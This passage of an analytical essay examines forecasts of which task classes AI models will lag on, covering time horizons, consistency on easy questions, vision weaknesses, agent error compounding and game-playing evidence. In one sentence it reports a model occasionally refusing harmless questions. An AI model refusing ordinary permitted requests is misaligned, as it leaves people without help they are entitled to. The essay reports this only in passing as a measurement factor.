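The data for computer use were poor. For OSWorld, a test in which a model operates ordinary programs by looking at the screen, METR had only overall scores, so it assumed that β was the same as for its own tasks. It took human times from the length of demonstrations and adjusted them because people had completed only 72% of the tasks. The cause of models' weakness at computer use was also unclear. The OSWorld paper reports inaccurate mouse clicks in 75% of the failures examined, which suggests a narrow problem with clicking. But models also did poorly on WebArena, where they could read the web page's code instead of a picture of it.

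The method doesn't work on some tests. Models answered questions about hour-long videos only somewhat less well than questions about short ones, so video length was not a useful measure of difficulty. METR also warned that researchers may tend to build benchmarks for domains where they expect progress soon. That would leave out the domains where AI is most likely to lag. In a later note on the method, METR (2026) put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon at only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, a task outside the usual benchmarks.

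### Whether abilities rise together

METR's curve is fairly steep, so a modest improvement can take a model from failing most tasks of a certain length to completing most of them. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a crashing wave, in contrast to a rising tide, in which success improves by similar amounts on short and long tasks. Past scores are easier to extrapolate if progress resembles a rising tide, because workers and forecasters see partial success for years before AI becomes reliable.

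To find out which pattern fits ordinary work, the MIT researchers started with O*NET, the US government's database of what people do in each occupation. They kept tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. From 6,648 of these tasks they made 12,078 concrete examples and had five of 41 models attempt each one. People with experience of the work rated the answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager could accept the answer without edits.

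Success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. A tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, which takes a model's success rate from 60% to about 53%. When the researchers fitted their curve to METR's earlier data on software and research, the log-odds fell by 1.08, which takes the rate from 60% to about 34%. Removing the shortest METR tasks hardly changed that result. Errors in workers' estimates of task length could flatten the curve, but the typical error would have to be more than fivefold to explain the whole difference. The researchers think the kind of task probably matters more, since much office work lacks the definite answer that finding a bug has.

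The rising tide also appears across model generations, with models from 2025 doing better than those from 2023 and 2024 by about the same amount at every task length. Among models released at the same time, larger ones had their biggest advantage over smaller ones on short tasks. Newer models also improved by similar amounts across most types of job, which is good evidence that the order of those jobs won't change much in the next few years.

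Success rates ranged from 49.8% for legal tasks to 69.0% for text-based tasks in installation, maintenance and repair. Leading models improve by about 0.36 in log-odds per year, and at that pace the success rate on legal tasks would take roughly 2.2 years to reach 69%. This is a rough estimate, because the two success rates are averages that include weaker models.

The study also shows why forecasters shouldn't compare doubling times from different domains without checking how steeply success falls with task length. On these work tasks, the horizon (the task length at which models reach a given success rate) doubled every 2.7 months. This seems faster than in METR's data because success on the work tasks barely depends on length, so a small improvement at every length raises the horizon a lot. With a slope four times as steep, like the one for METR's tasks, the same annual improvement would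 give a doubling time of 10.8 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates, and by that measure failures take 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve.

The broad improvement may not extend to the tasks most likely to lag. The researchers left out tasks for which GPT-4 predicted little benefit from language models, as well as tasks that require opening files, using software or talking to people over several rounds. They also put all the necessary information in the prompt.

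### Turning a gap into a lag

When two domains have similar curves and improve at the same rate, a gap between their time horizons translates directly into a delay. Let R be the leading domain's horizon divided by the weaker domain's, and let D be the doubling time. The weaker domain has to double log₂(R) times to reach the leader's present level, so

lag = D × log₂(R).

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. At that rate, a 50-fold gap, or 5.64 doublings, would take about 20 months to close, and a 1,000-fold gap would take about three years. METR's estimate of two years for computer use in 2025 fits the same formula, because 5.64 doublings at four months each take about 23 months.

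The result changes a great deal if the two domains improve at different rates. The table assumes the leading domain keeps doubling every 3.6 months and starts 50 times ahead.

| Doubling time of the weaker domain | Time to reach the leader's present level | Gap at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 months | 10 months | 7-fold |
| 3.6 months | 20 months | 50-fold |
| 7.2 months | 41 months | 2,500-fold |

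In the last row, the weaker domain improves exponentially for almost three and a half years and still falls further behind. METR estimated a doubling time of 20 months for Tesla's software. At that rate, a 50-fold gap would take more than nine years to cover.

The lag in reaching the human level can also differ from the lag in reaching the leader's present level. Suppose the human level in both domains is a horizon eight times the leader's present one. The leader needs three more doublings, or about 11 months. A weaker domain whose horizon doubles every 7.2 months needs 8.64 doublings, or about 62 months, so it lags by about 51 months instead of 41. If both domains improve at the same rate, the lag is 20 months wherever the human level lies.

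Because the formula uses a logarithm, errors in the horizons matter less than errors in the growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. A large systematic error in human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If such an error affected only one of two domains, it would change a 20-month lag by about four months, whereas halving the weaker domain's growth rate would add 20 months.

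Another difficulty is that some doublings are easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks and dropped the assumption that difficulty rises at a constant rate with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

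If the same were true of computer use, a 50-fold gap could be much less serious than it looks. If the weaker domain had a horizon of 2 minutes and the leading domain had one of 100 minutes, more than two thirds of the doublings between them would fall in the easy range. This isn't a safe assumption, however, because clicking through a long series of screens may get harder with length in a way that software tasks do not.

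The lag also depends on the success rate required. Most adults succeed nearly every time at the tasks considered here, so a 50% success rate is below human level. With β at 0.6, a model has a 98% chance of success only on tasks about 90 times shorter than its 50% horizon. At 3.6 months per doubling, its 98% horizon would take nearly two years to reach its present 50% horizon. Requiring 98% success instead of 50% would therefore delay a forecast slightly more than a 50-fold gap between domains would.

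That calculation extends METR's curve further than the evidence justifies. According to the METR note, measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. With fewer tasks, a tester could miss the kind of task that a model fails. Time horizons are therefore least informative about the rare, simple mistakes that started this dispute.

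### When the growth rate changes

Forecasts of time horizons have had mixed success. In January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a median forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year, made by extending the trend and allowing for some acceleration. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and Cotra, who now works at METR, thought the forecast was much too low. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. METR had added harder tasks by then, so the figures aren't fully comparable, but the original forecast looks better than Cotra feared.

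Longer forecasts depend more on the growth rate. The METR note from January still put the long-run doubling time at six to seven months and forecast that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. If the horizon started at 27 hours and doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours around September 2027. That moves the forecast by more than two years, even though software is probably the best-measured domain.

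The same acceleration may have made other domains lag more. Epoch AI found that progress in programming and mathematics sped up around when reasoning models appeared in 2024, but cautioned that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have sped up as much. If the doubling time for software fell from seven months to 3.6 while another domain's stayed at seven, the other domain would start to fall behind even though it was improving at the same rate as before. A forecaster who looked only at that domain's past scores would miss the growing gap.

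METR's November update included some tasks whose results are hard to check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results make judgement a reasonable candidate for a class of tasks that will lag, though designing a useful test of AI isn't an easy task, since few adults could do it without training.

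The test design result doesn't show how fast models are improving, though, so we can't use it to estimate how long the lag will last. If 1% of a model's designs were useful, staff who read 20 of them would have an 82% chance of finding no useful ones. If 5% of a later model's designs were useful, a fivefold improvement, that chance would still be 36%. Grading each design in detail, rather than just as useful or not, could show whether models are improving before any of them produces a useful design.

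## Easy tasks that the best models still get wrong

Kelly and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, built Humanity's First Exam to measure the simple mistakes that time horizons miss. It has 544 questions in 136 families of four, and each family tests one skill in slightly different ways. In one family, each question requires a model to name the colours of different letters: the second letter of each word in a picture, the third letter of each word on a neon sign, every vowel in a phrase, and the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard.

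Eighteen models answered each question six times without tools. On a single try, the five best got between 96% and 98% right. Four volunteers answered the first question in each family with pen and paper and got 90.8% right. That figure slightly overstates people's accuracy, because the researchers kept only families whose first question at least three of the four volunteers had solved. Before this selection and a later check for bad questions, the volunteers scored 80.3%. Most of the volunteers' mistakes were slips, such as leaving out a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence.

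The best models have already passed the human level on this exam, if that means what a typical adult gets right on one try. We don't know whether they are also more consistent than people, because no volunteer answered the same question repeatedly or saw its variants.

### How the exam measures consistency

Let c be the number of correct answers a model gives in its six attempts at a question. Its single-try accuracy is c/6. Its consistency on that question is the chance that four attempts picked at random from the six are all correct:

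consistency = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Six correct answers give a score of 1, five give 5/15 or one third, four give 1/15, and three or fewer give zero. The score for a family is the product of the scores for its four questions, so it estimates the chance that a model would get 16 answers out of 16 right.

The exam also measures a model's best performance as the chance that at least one of those 16 answers is right. This is 100% for each of the top 11 models. Family consistency is much lower, averaging 85.8% among the top five, with a range from 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The weakest of the 18 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, was right 68.7% of the time on a single try but had a family consistency of only 18.6%.

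Any model that sometimes makes mistakes will do worse when it has to be right 16 times in a row. The top five averaged 96.9% on a single try. If every attempt were independent, they would get all 16 right about 60% of the time (0.969¹⁶). They did much better, so their mistakes must be bunched together. The next table shows how much the bunching matters for an imaginary model that makes 24 mistakes in 576 attempts across 24 families. Its single-try accuracy is 95.8% in every row.

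| Where the 24 mistakes fall | Family consistency |
|---|---|
| One mistake in each family | 33% |
| At random | About 51% |
| Every attempt at one question, in each of four families | 83% |
| Every attempt at all four questions in one family | 96% |

Gemini 4 Carbon, with a single-try accuracy of 95.6% and a consistency of 80.5%, is closest to the third row. Its mistakes cluster on particular questions and extend only slightly to others in the same family. Kelly and colleagues checked this by calculating what each model's consistency would be if its results on the four questions in a family were independent. For Gemini 4 Carbon, it would be 77.4%, about three points below the actual figure. Among the 12 best models, the difference was at most 7.8 points.

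GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes are even more concentrated. It was right 97.8% of the time on one try and only 97.9% when allowed four. It seems to get about 11 of the 544 questions wrong nearly every time and almost all the others right. Its remaining failures are stable weaknesses, but each is very narrow.

Different companies' models also tend to fail the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and the 18 models together got it wrong in 78 of 108 attempts. They made 11 mistakes in 324 attempts at the other three questions in that family. The researchers had checked the family and found the questions clear and the reference answers correct. So most leading models can fail a question repeatedly and still usually answer almost identical ones correctly.

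### Which weaknesses lasted from June to November

The exam is a small natural experiment because of how the researchers built it. They drew up a list of skills from model failures that people had shared on social media. In May and June 2026 they wrote new questions for each skill, and kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. At least one of the same five models or two newer ones had to get each variant wrong. Sixteen of the 18 models in the final results came out after the researchers finished collecting questions.

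A prediction in June that November's best model would fail these questions would have been wrong about nearly all of them. But a question could get into the exam with few failures. Five models tried each question four times, and if each of those 20 attempts had a 5% chance of going wrong, there would be a 64% chance of at least one mistake. One of the five models was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is small and cheap. Another, GPT-5.5, later got 84.5% of the final questions right on a single try, even though the researchers had chosen some of them because GPT-5.5 failed them.

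Comparing models that weren't used to choose the questions gives a fairer measure of progress. GPT-5.6 Sol got 12.8% of its answers wrong and GPT-6.2 Sol got 2.7% wrong, which is still roughly a fivefold drop in errors.

The categories improved by different amounts. This table gives family consistency for one of the five models from June and two of the newer ones.

| Category | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 4 Carbon | GPT-6.2 Astra |
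|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and rule-following | 80.9% | 97.5% | 98.3% |
| Reasoning and language | 43.3% | 83.7% | 88.9% |
| Space and position | 31.1% | 73.1% | 90.1% |
| Vision | 21.1% | 69.9% | 90.2% |

Vision was the weakest category for both Google's older model and its newer one, so a June forecast that vision would keep lagging would have been right about Gemini. It would have been only partly right about GPT-6.2 Astra, which did about as well on vision as on reasoning and space. The reasoning category has only 18 families, so chance results on a couple of questions could change its rank.

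Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The most common were misjudging positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). An AI judge assigned these causes, and a second judge from another company agreed in 84% of cases.

The 73% figure is high partly because 58% of the questions include pictures. Even after allowing for this, a question with a picture produced at least about twice as many wrong answers as one without. The figure also mostly describes weaker models, since the five best models gave only 9% of the wrong answers, while the two weakest gave a third.

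People showed the opposite pattern. On the 315 first questions that the volunteers tried, they were most accurate on vision and least accurate on mathematics and rule-following. Across 19 narrower skills, people's accuracy correlated with the models' at −0.64. Because the researchers wrote every question to make models fail, Narayanan's objection about selected tasks applies here too, and the correlation is weaker evidence for Moravec's paradox than it appears.

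### Two years of tests of simple seeing

Vision is the best candidate so far for a class of tasks whose lag could be forecast, because researchers have found the same broad weakness in several generations of models. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, July 2024) tested four leading models on seven tasks with simple shapes, such as saying whether two circles overlapped, how many times two lines crossed, or which letter of a word had a red oval around it.

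The four models averaged 58% accuracy, where guessing would give 24%. GPT-4o counted line crossings correctly 42% of the time, not much better than the 33% expected from guessing. It did very well on opticians' eye charts, where each symbol stands alone. Most models also improved, some to nearly 100%, when the researchers put more space between the shapes. So the models had trouble with the exact positions of things that touched or overlapped, rather than with small or faint symbols in general.

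Reading a clock, a more familiar case, depends on the angles of two overlapping hands. In *Evidence of Cognitive Deficits and Developmental Advances in Generative AI*, also from 2024, five models were shown a clock and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet could read the time. Fu, González and colleagues (2025), in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, thought models probably failed because their training data contained too few pictures of clocks at different times. Extra training improved GPT-4.1's clock reading, but its limits on different kinds of clock made them question whether it had learned to tell the time or had only learned patterns in its training pictures, which would patch the problem rather than fix it.

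By November 2026, researchers trusted newer models enough to use them to read clocks. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) used GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, along with a dedicated clock-reading system, to check whether computer-generated clocks were legible. Few people would have chosen GPT-4o for this, but the use of newer models is only indirect evidence that they read clocks well.

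*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) collected 388 visual questions based on textbooks and developmental tests for children under 12. Adults scored 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, and in a smaller pilot study it was about 20% behind six-year-olds. One of its worst results was on following tangled lines from one end to the other, where it scored 13% and adults scored 89.5%.

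The most recent test in this series, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), has 522 questions about what a picture or video implies, so seeing accurately is not enough to answer them. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives examples that three leading models got wrong on all three attempts. One is whether two more white books would fit on a shelf (they would, in the gaps already there). Another is which way the wind is blowing a striped flag (towards the camera). The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, and people scored 93.1%.

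| Test | Date | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | July 2024 | 77.8% | 100% assumed |
| BabyVision | January 2026 | 49.7% | 94.1% |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | October 2026 | 53.6% | 93.1% |

Each row of this table has new questions, and people tend to design new tests around whatever models still find hard, so the table doesn't show that models made no progress in two years. GPT-6 Astra's scores varied widely with the choice of questions. It answered 96.8% of questions correctly on Humanity's First Exam, where most questions involve a picture, and 53.6% on Humanity's Sixth Sense.

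The human scores also depend on how the questions were selected. Guo and colleagues kept a question only if every reviewer agreed on the answer, and 15% of the questions survived. People will naturally do well on questions that people agree about. But the reviewers mostly rejected questions for being debatable or for testing only eyesight, so the remaining questions are a less biased sample of models' abilities than a set of questions that some model had already failed.

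Scores on a single test are a better guide to progress. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.5%, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5 came out a few months apart in 2026. Measured in log-odds, Anthropic's models would need about three more gains as large as the one between those two models to reach the human score, which would take roughly a year at that pace. OpenAI's Sol models improved less steadily, from 30.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 31.2% for GPT-6 Sol and 46.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol. A year is therefore a loose guess, but these results give no reason to expect vision to lag by a decade.

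The forecast that a whole class of tasks will lag has done well or badly depending on its wording. In 2024, "Vision will still be a weak point in late 2026" would have been a good forecast, and it would have held up even as reasoning models changed much else. But it is so broad that critics could keep it true by switching their example from overlapping circles to the wind in a flag. A forecast that named tangled lines or clock hands would have been riskier, and someone could check it by giving current models the old pictures.

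### Why models misread pictures

A model that accepts images usually has a separate network, called a vision encoder, that turns the picture into lists of numbers. The language model then processes these numbers together with the question. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suspected that details get lost because the encoder processes the picture without any information about the question. For example, an encoder that summarises a picture as "two circles" may leave out whether they touch.

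Their own experiment suggested that the failure happens after the encoder, at least in small models. They trained a very simple classifier to answer two of the shape tasks directly from the encoder's numbers, and it was right more than 99% of the time. The information had reached the language model, which failed to turn it into a correct answer. This resembles the car wash question, where models had the relevant knowledge and didn't use it. The researchers tested only two small open models this way, so the encoder may still be the problem in other systems or on other tasks.

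Some visual facts are also hard to put into words. A person can trace a tangled line with a finger but would struggle to describe its path in a paragraph. Chen and colleagues therefore gave some of their questions to image generators and asked them to draw the answer. The generators showed promise on tasks such as tracing lines but were not reliable. If the difficulty of putting visual facts into words is the main cause of the failures, models that can draw while they think might improve quickly.

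Models also misjudge depth. When one object overlaps another in a photograph, they often take the two to be close together in the scene. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause and attributed 53% to misperceiving what was visible, including depth errors. Another 41% came from failing to infer something hidden or unstated, such as a person's motive. Only 5% were errors of logic after the model had the facts right.

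That breakdown helps explain why extra reasoning improves accuracy less on picture puzzles than on text puzzles. If a model perceives a picture correctly 80% of the time and then reasons correctly 90% of the time, it answers 72% of questions correctly. Perfect reasoning would raise that only to 80%. On a text puzzle that the model always reads correctly, the same improvement in reasoning would raise accuracy from 90% to 100%.

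In Humanity's First Exam, longer reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Across all 18 models, it added an average of 28.5 points on following strict instructions and 1.9 points on counting objects. GPT-6.2 Astra was a partial exception, as its vision score rose from 83.7% to 90.2%.

Reasoning can even replace a correct impression with a wrong one. *Perception First* (2026) describes a system for answering questions about what a video implies. A prompt to attend to depth cues lowered the model's accuracy by 5.8 points because it overrode what the model had already seen correctly. The best version of the system scored 81.2 and 78.9 on the test's two measures, while people without special expertise scored 83.0 and 85.6, so by June 2026 a model had come close to people on at least one test of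 this kind.

Looking at a picture again helps models more than thinking for longer. Guo and colleagues let models use tools in steps to inspect parts of a picture more closely. On a subset of the questions, this raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.8% to 51.3% and GPT-6 Astra's to 59.3%. The tools reduced most kinds of perceptual error. But enlarging a flat picture doesn't add information about depth, and mistaking overlap for closeness still caused 101 failures, compared with 102 without the tools.

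Inspecting an image more doesn't always improve a model's score. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test on scientific images, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored nearly the same, although Claude used tools 3.6 times as often.

These explanations imply different delays. Developers could fix a shortage of clock pictures in the training data within months if they chose to. An encoder that discards the wrong details might need a new design, which would take longer. The evolutionary account of vision implies the longest delay, but the speed of recent gains fits the explanations with shorter delays better.

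### What the jaggedness index can and can't show

If weaknesses such as vision are catching up, models should be getting less jagged. The jaggedness index did fall from one Gemini model to the next, but Morris and colleagues offered that comparison only to illustrate the method, and the arithmetic shows why it can't establish a trend.

With two tasks, the average of the human-scaled scores z lies halfway between them, so their standard deviation, J, is simply half the gap:

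J = |z₁ − z₂| / 2.

The index is (1.99 + 1.02)/2, or about 1.50, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and (2.29 − 0.47)/2, or 0.91, for Gemini 3 Pro. If the second task had been one on which the newer model did no better than the older one, Gemini 3 Pro's index would have been about 1.65, and it would have seemed more jagged than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The choice of tests also pushes the index down as models improve. Gemini 3 Pro already scored 14.25 out of 15 on the mathematics contest, and a perfect score would be only 2.50 standard deviations above the human average. Scores on the visual puzzles had much more room to rise. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have an index of 0.47, however uneven its abilities were on harder questions.

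Whether a gap between tasks is narrowing can also depend on the scale used to measure it. On Humanity's First Exam, the gap in consistency between mathematics and vision narrowed from 18.6 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra to 8.1 for GPT-6.2 Astra. But the gap widened when measured in odds, with the odds of passing a mathematics family rising from 4.4 to 6.3 times the odds of passing a vision family. Neither measure is precise, since the newer model's mathematics score is less than one family short of perfect.

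To show a trend convincingly, a study would need several generations of models and dozens of tasks, chosen before anyone saw the results and hard enough that no model came near the maximum score. Comparing only two models isn't enough to tell a trend from an accident, even with a long list of tasks.

### Small error rates over a long task

A 2% error rate matters more in a long task than on a single question. If a task takes 30 steps, each with an independent 98% chance of success, and one mistake ruins the result, the chance of finishing correctly is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. This is the usual argument that easy mistakes will keep AI from doing long pieces of work, even after it has all the difficult skills the work requires.

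The argument assumes that an agent never notices a mistake. If it caught and corrected half of them, the effective error rate would be 1% per step, and it would finish 74% of the time. If it caught nine in ten, it would finish 94% of the time. An agent can correct mistakes this way by running its own program, seeing the wrong output and trying again. It also finishes more tasks if its mistakes all fall on a few kinds of step, because it can complete every task that avoids those steps.

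*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name, which tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The score is how often the agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

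Compounding helps explain rapid gains like this. If every project had 30 independent steps, a success rate of 2.5% would correspond to 88.4% on each step, and 41.3% would correspond to 97.1%. Agents would finish 16 times as many projects if their error rate on each step fell to a quarter. Real projects vary in length, and agents can also fail because they lack a difficult skill, so these figures don't estimate how often agents make mistakes on easy steps. But the arithmetic behind the pessimistic argument also implies that success rates will rise suddenly once errors become rare.

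Easy-task failures are also a poor guide to which model will do best on long projects. Claude Fable 5.2 had a family consistency of 73.7% on Humanity's First Exam, compared with 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra, and its occasional refusals to answer harmless questions explain only part of the difference. Yet Claude Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra's roughly 21% on the Remote Labor Index. Agents can use tools and recheck their work on a freelance project but not on the exam, so an agent that makes more small mistakes can still score higher on projects if it is better at finding them.

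## What evidence would settle the question

Erdil has twice described results that would change his forecast. In the 2023 dialogue that Habryka published, another participant asked him to imagine an AI system trained on one unfamiliar video game after another, all of them platform games, point-and-click adventures or visual novels. The system then learns to play a first-person shooter decently in about an hour. Erdil said that seeing this in 2025 would probably move him "substantially" towards agreeing with the questioner. According to a summary he approved, his forecast would then be closer to Cotra's. Her median was 13 years away, while his was 40.

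How different the new game is from the old ones matters a great deal. Later in the dialogue, Kokotajlo described a series of hypothetical events, including a model in early 2025 that could play board games and some video games decently on the first try. At that step, Erdil raised his estimate of the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2027 only from 12% to 15%, because he assumed that the games would mostly resemble ones the model had already seen.

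In the 2025 podcast by Erdil and Barnett, Erdil said he wanted to see a clear, rapid trend on a test of agency he could trust, or models becoming much better at Pokémon games. Existing games would count, but games whose walkthroughs the model did not know would be stronger evidence. He said this would change his mind even more than the revenue growth that had shortened his forecast.

### Pokémon and other games since 2025

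Claude finished *Pokémon Red* in 2026. According to *On getting unstuck*, Claude gradually got better at remembering, at spatial reasoning and at avoiding tunnel vision, with no single breakthrough. It still got stuck often, but it had become just good enough to get past the last obstacles.

Claude also had help from a harness, the software that shows a model the game, stores its notes and turns its decisions into button presses. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* notes that projects with other companies' models use harnesses that help much more. But Claude's harness changed fairly often, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the model without running the older models again in the newest harness. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* warns that the game is too long and expensive to run as a rigorous benchmark.

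In June 2026, Anthropic reported a cleaner result, in which Claude Fable 5 finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of *Pokémon Red*, using only screenshots, with no maps or navigation aids. This is a large improvement on results from VideoGameBench, a test in which models also play from screenshots but in real time. Hu notes in *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* that the best models had completed 0.48% of the games in that test. Hu, a Pokémon fan who had built a simple harness, also points out that Anthropic did not publish its harness, the number of steps or the number of attempts. The number of attempts matters because one success in fifty would be much weaker evidence than a success on the only attempt.

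Claude Fable 5 could also recall the game's walkthrough. In Hu's own *FireRed* run, it wrote down the name of an item, Oak's Parcel, 141 turns before the game first showed it. Hu then tried *Pokémon Sapphire*, set in a different region, and found that the model recalled that region just as well (*Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only*). Success at either game is therefore weak evidence that a model can progress through an unfamiliar game.

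In *The Brave Wanderer*, Hu ran a fairer test by having Claude Fable 5 play 2,000 turns of *Pokémon Team Rocket Edition*, a fan-made game released in January 2026. This is close to what Erdil asked for in 2025, but one run of one game can't show how reliable a model is or how fast models are improving. It is also far from what he discussed in 2023. Fan-made Pokémon games generally keep the familiar creatures and battle rules, so a model has to learn a new map and story rather than a new kind of game. The model also had more than an hour to play, since 2,000 turns would take just over seven hours at the pace of Hu's *Sapphire* run.

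ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to the 2023 condition. Its small, unfamiliar games have no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and goal by playing. SnipVote's *Nvidia just showed that the harness, not the AI model* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% by itself and 100% in a harness that Nvidia researchers built to manage its memory and supervise its work.

Whether the 100% meets Erdil's condition depends on what the engineers knew when they built the harness. If the harness contains only general methods, such as keeping notes on which actions had which effects, it can reasonably be counted as part of the AI system. If the engineers adjusted it after watching the model fail at the same games, they did some of the learning themselves. Nvidia could find out by running the unchanged harness on games that other people designed afterwards.

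Help can also come from another model. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) describes a system called Jev that finished the game in under a week. Jev is not a language model. It only picks from a list of possible actions, which is much easier than working out the choices from a picture, and Claude Opus 5 coached it when it reached dead ends.

Models have improved rapidly at other games, but these gains don't show much transfer. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that leading models, which could barely win this card game a few months earlier, now win at least 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Anthropic found that letting models save notes to files between games improved Claude Fable 5's play three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8's. This suggests that newer models are better at learning from their own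 experience, but *Slay the Spire* is well known, so the result is limited evidence of how well they would learn an unfamiliar game.

*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gives each model the hour that Erdil's condition specifies, but for a different task. The model writes a program that plays *StarCraft* and can test it in practice games. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, won 7% of its games against three of the strongest human-written programs. A person would also struggle to beat those programs after an hour's work, so the low score does not show that models learn more slowly than people.

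| What Erdil asked for or agreed would count | Best evidence by early December 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Much better play at existing Pokémon games | Claude Fable 5 finished *FireRed* from screenshots | Yes, but it knew the walkthrough |
| Competence at Pokémon games with unknown walkthroughs | One run of a fan-made game | Not shown |
| A rapid trend on a trusted test of agency | The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months | Probably, if Erdil trusts the test |
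| Learning a new kind of game in about an hour | 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a custom harness | Not shown |

Erdil should probably have shortened his forecast by now under his 2025 conditions, because scores on the Remote Labor Index rose so quickly. The evidence on the 2023 condition is too weak to justify the larger change he described. A clear success would show that transfer had improved, which would make large hidden gaps less likely. But it wouldn't show which tasks will lag, or whether anyone could have named them in advance.

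### How to test forecasts about task classes

A fair test of forecasts about which classes of task will lag would begin with a list of several hundred classes. People who haven't seen any models' scores could compile it from school courses, job descriptions and tests of mental ability. Researchers would then draw 40 classes at random, so that a class known for model failures would be no more likely to be chosen than any other.

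For each class, researchers would write 300 questions, try them on ordinary adults to set the human level, and divide them at random into three batches of 100. They would publish one batch, use another to test today's models, and keep the third secret until the final test. That test needs unused questions because a company can see any question that a tester sends to its model.

The secret questions would reveal patches. Suppose models score 40% on a class today, and later models score 90% on the published questions but 50% on the secret ones. The published score has risen 50 points, but the skill has improved by only about 10. With 100 questions in each batch, luck alone can produce a difference of up to about 14 points when scores are near 50%, so a 40-point difference would be clear evidence of a patch, but a 10-point difference would not.

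Forecasters would rank the 40 classes in the order they expect AI to master them and predict how long each will lag. They would make a separate ranking with each of five methods and publish all the predictions before seeing any results.

| Method | What puts a class late in the ranking | What accurate rankings would support |
|---|---|---|
| Current failures | Critics find many easy questions that models get wrong in a fixed number of hours | Treating failures as signs of lasting weakness |
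| Human-rated difficulty | Adults say the tasks are hard | The idea that AI masters tasks in roughly the order people find them hard |
| Current scores | Models get few of the secret questions right | Extrapolating from ordinary tests |
| Human variation | People with equal practice differ little | Erdil's version of Moravec's paradox |
| Diagnosed cause | Experiments trace the failures to a cause that is hard to remove | Forecasting from causes instead of lists of failures |

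Current failures can differ from current scores, because a critic could find ten striking mistakes in a class of tasks that models get right 99% of the time. Comparing the two would show whether searching for failures reveals anything an ordinary test misses.

The researchers should wait at least two years, and until developers have released at least two new generations of models and made a major change to how they train them. Two generations alone could take less than a year at the pace of 2026. The training change matters because Barnett and Erdil argue that such changes make old weaknesses a poor guide to new ones. If developers kept the same methods and the ranking stayed the same, that argument would remain untested.

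At the end, the researchers would rank the classes by when AI reached the adult level. They would put classes that AI had not yet mastered last, in order of how far it still had to go. They could then compare each forecast with the result using the rank correlation

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of classes and d is the difference between a class's predicted and actual rank. A perfect forecast has a correlation of 1, a random one has a correlation of about 0, and a forecast in exactly the wrong order has a correlation of −1.

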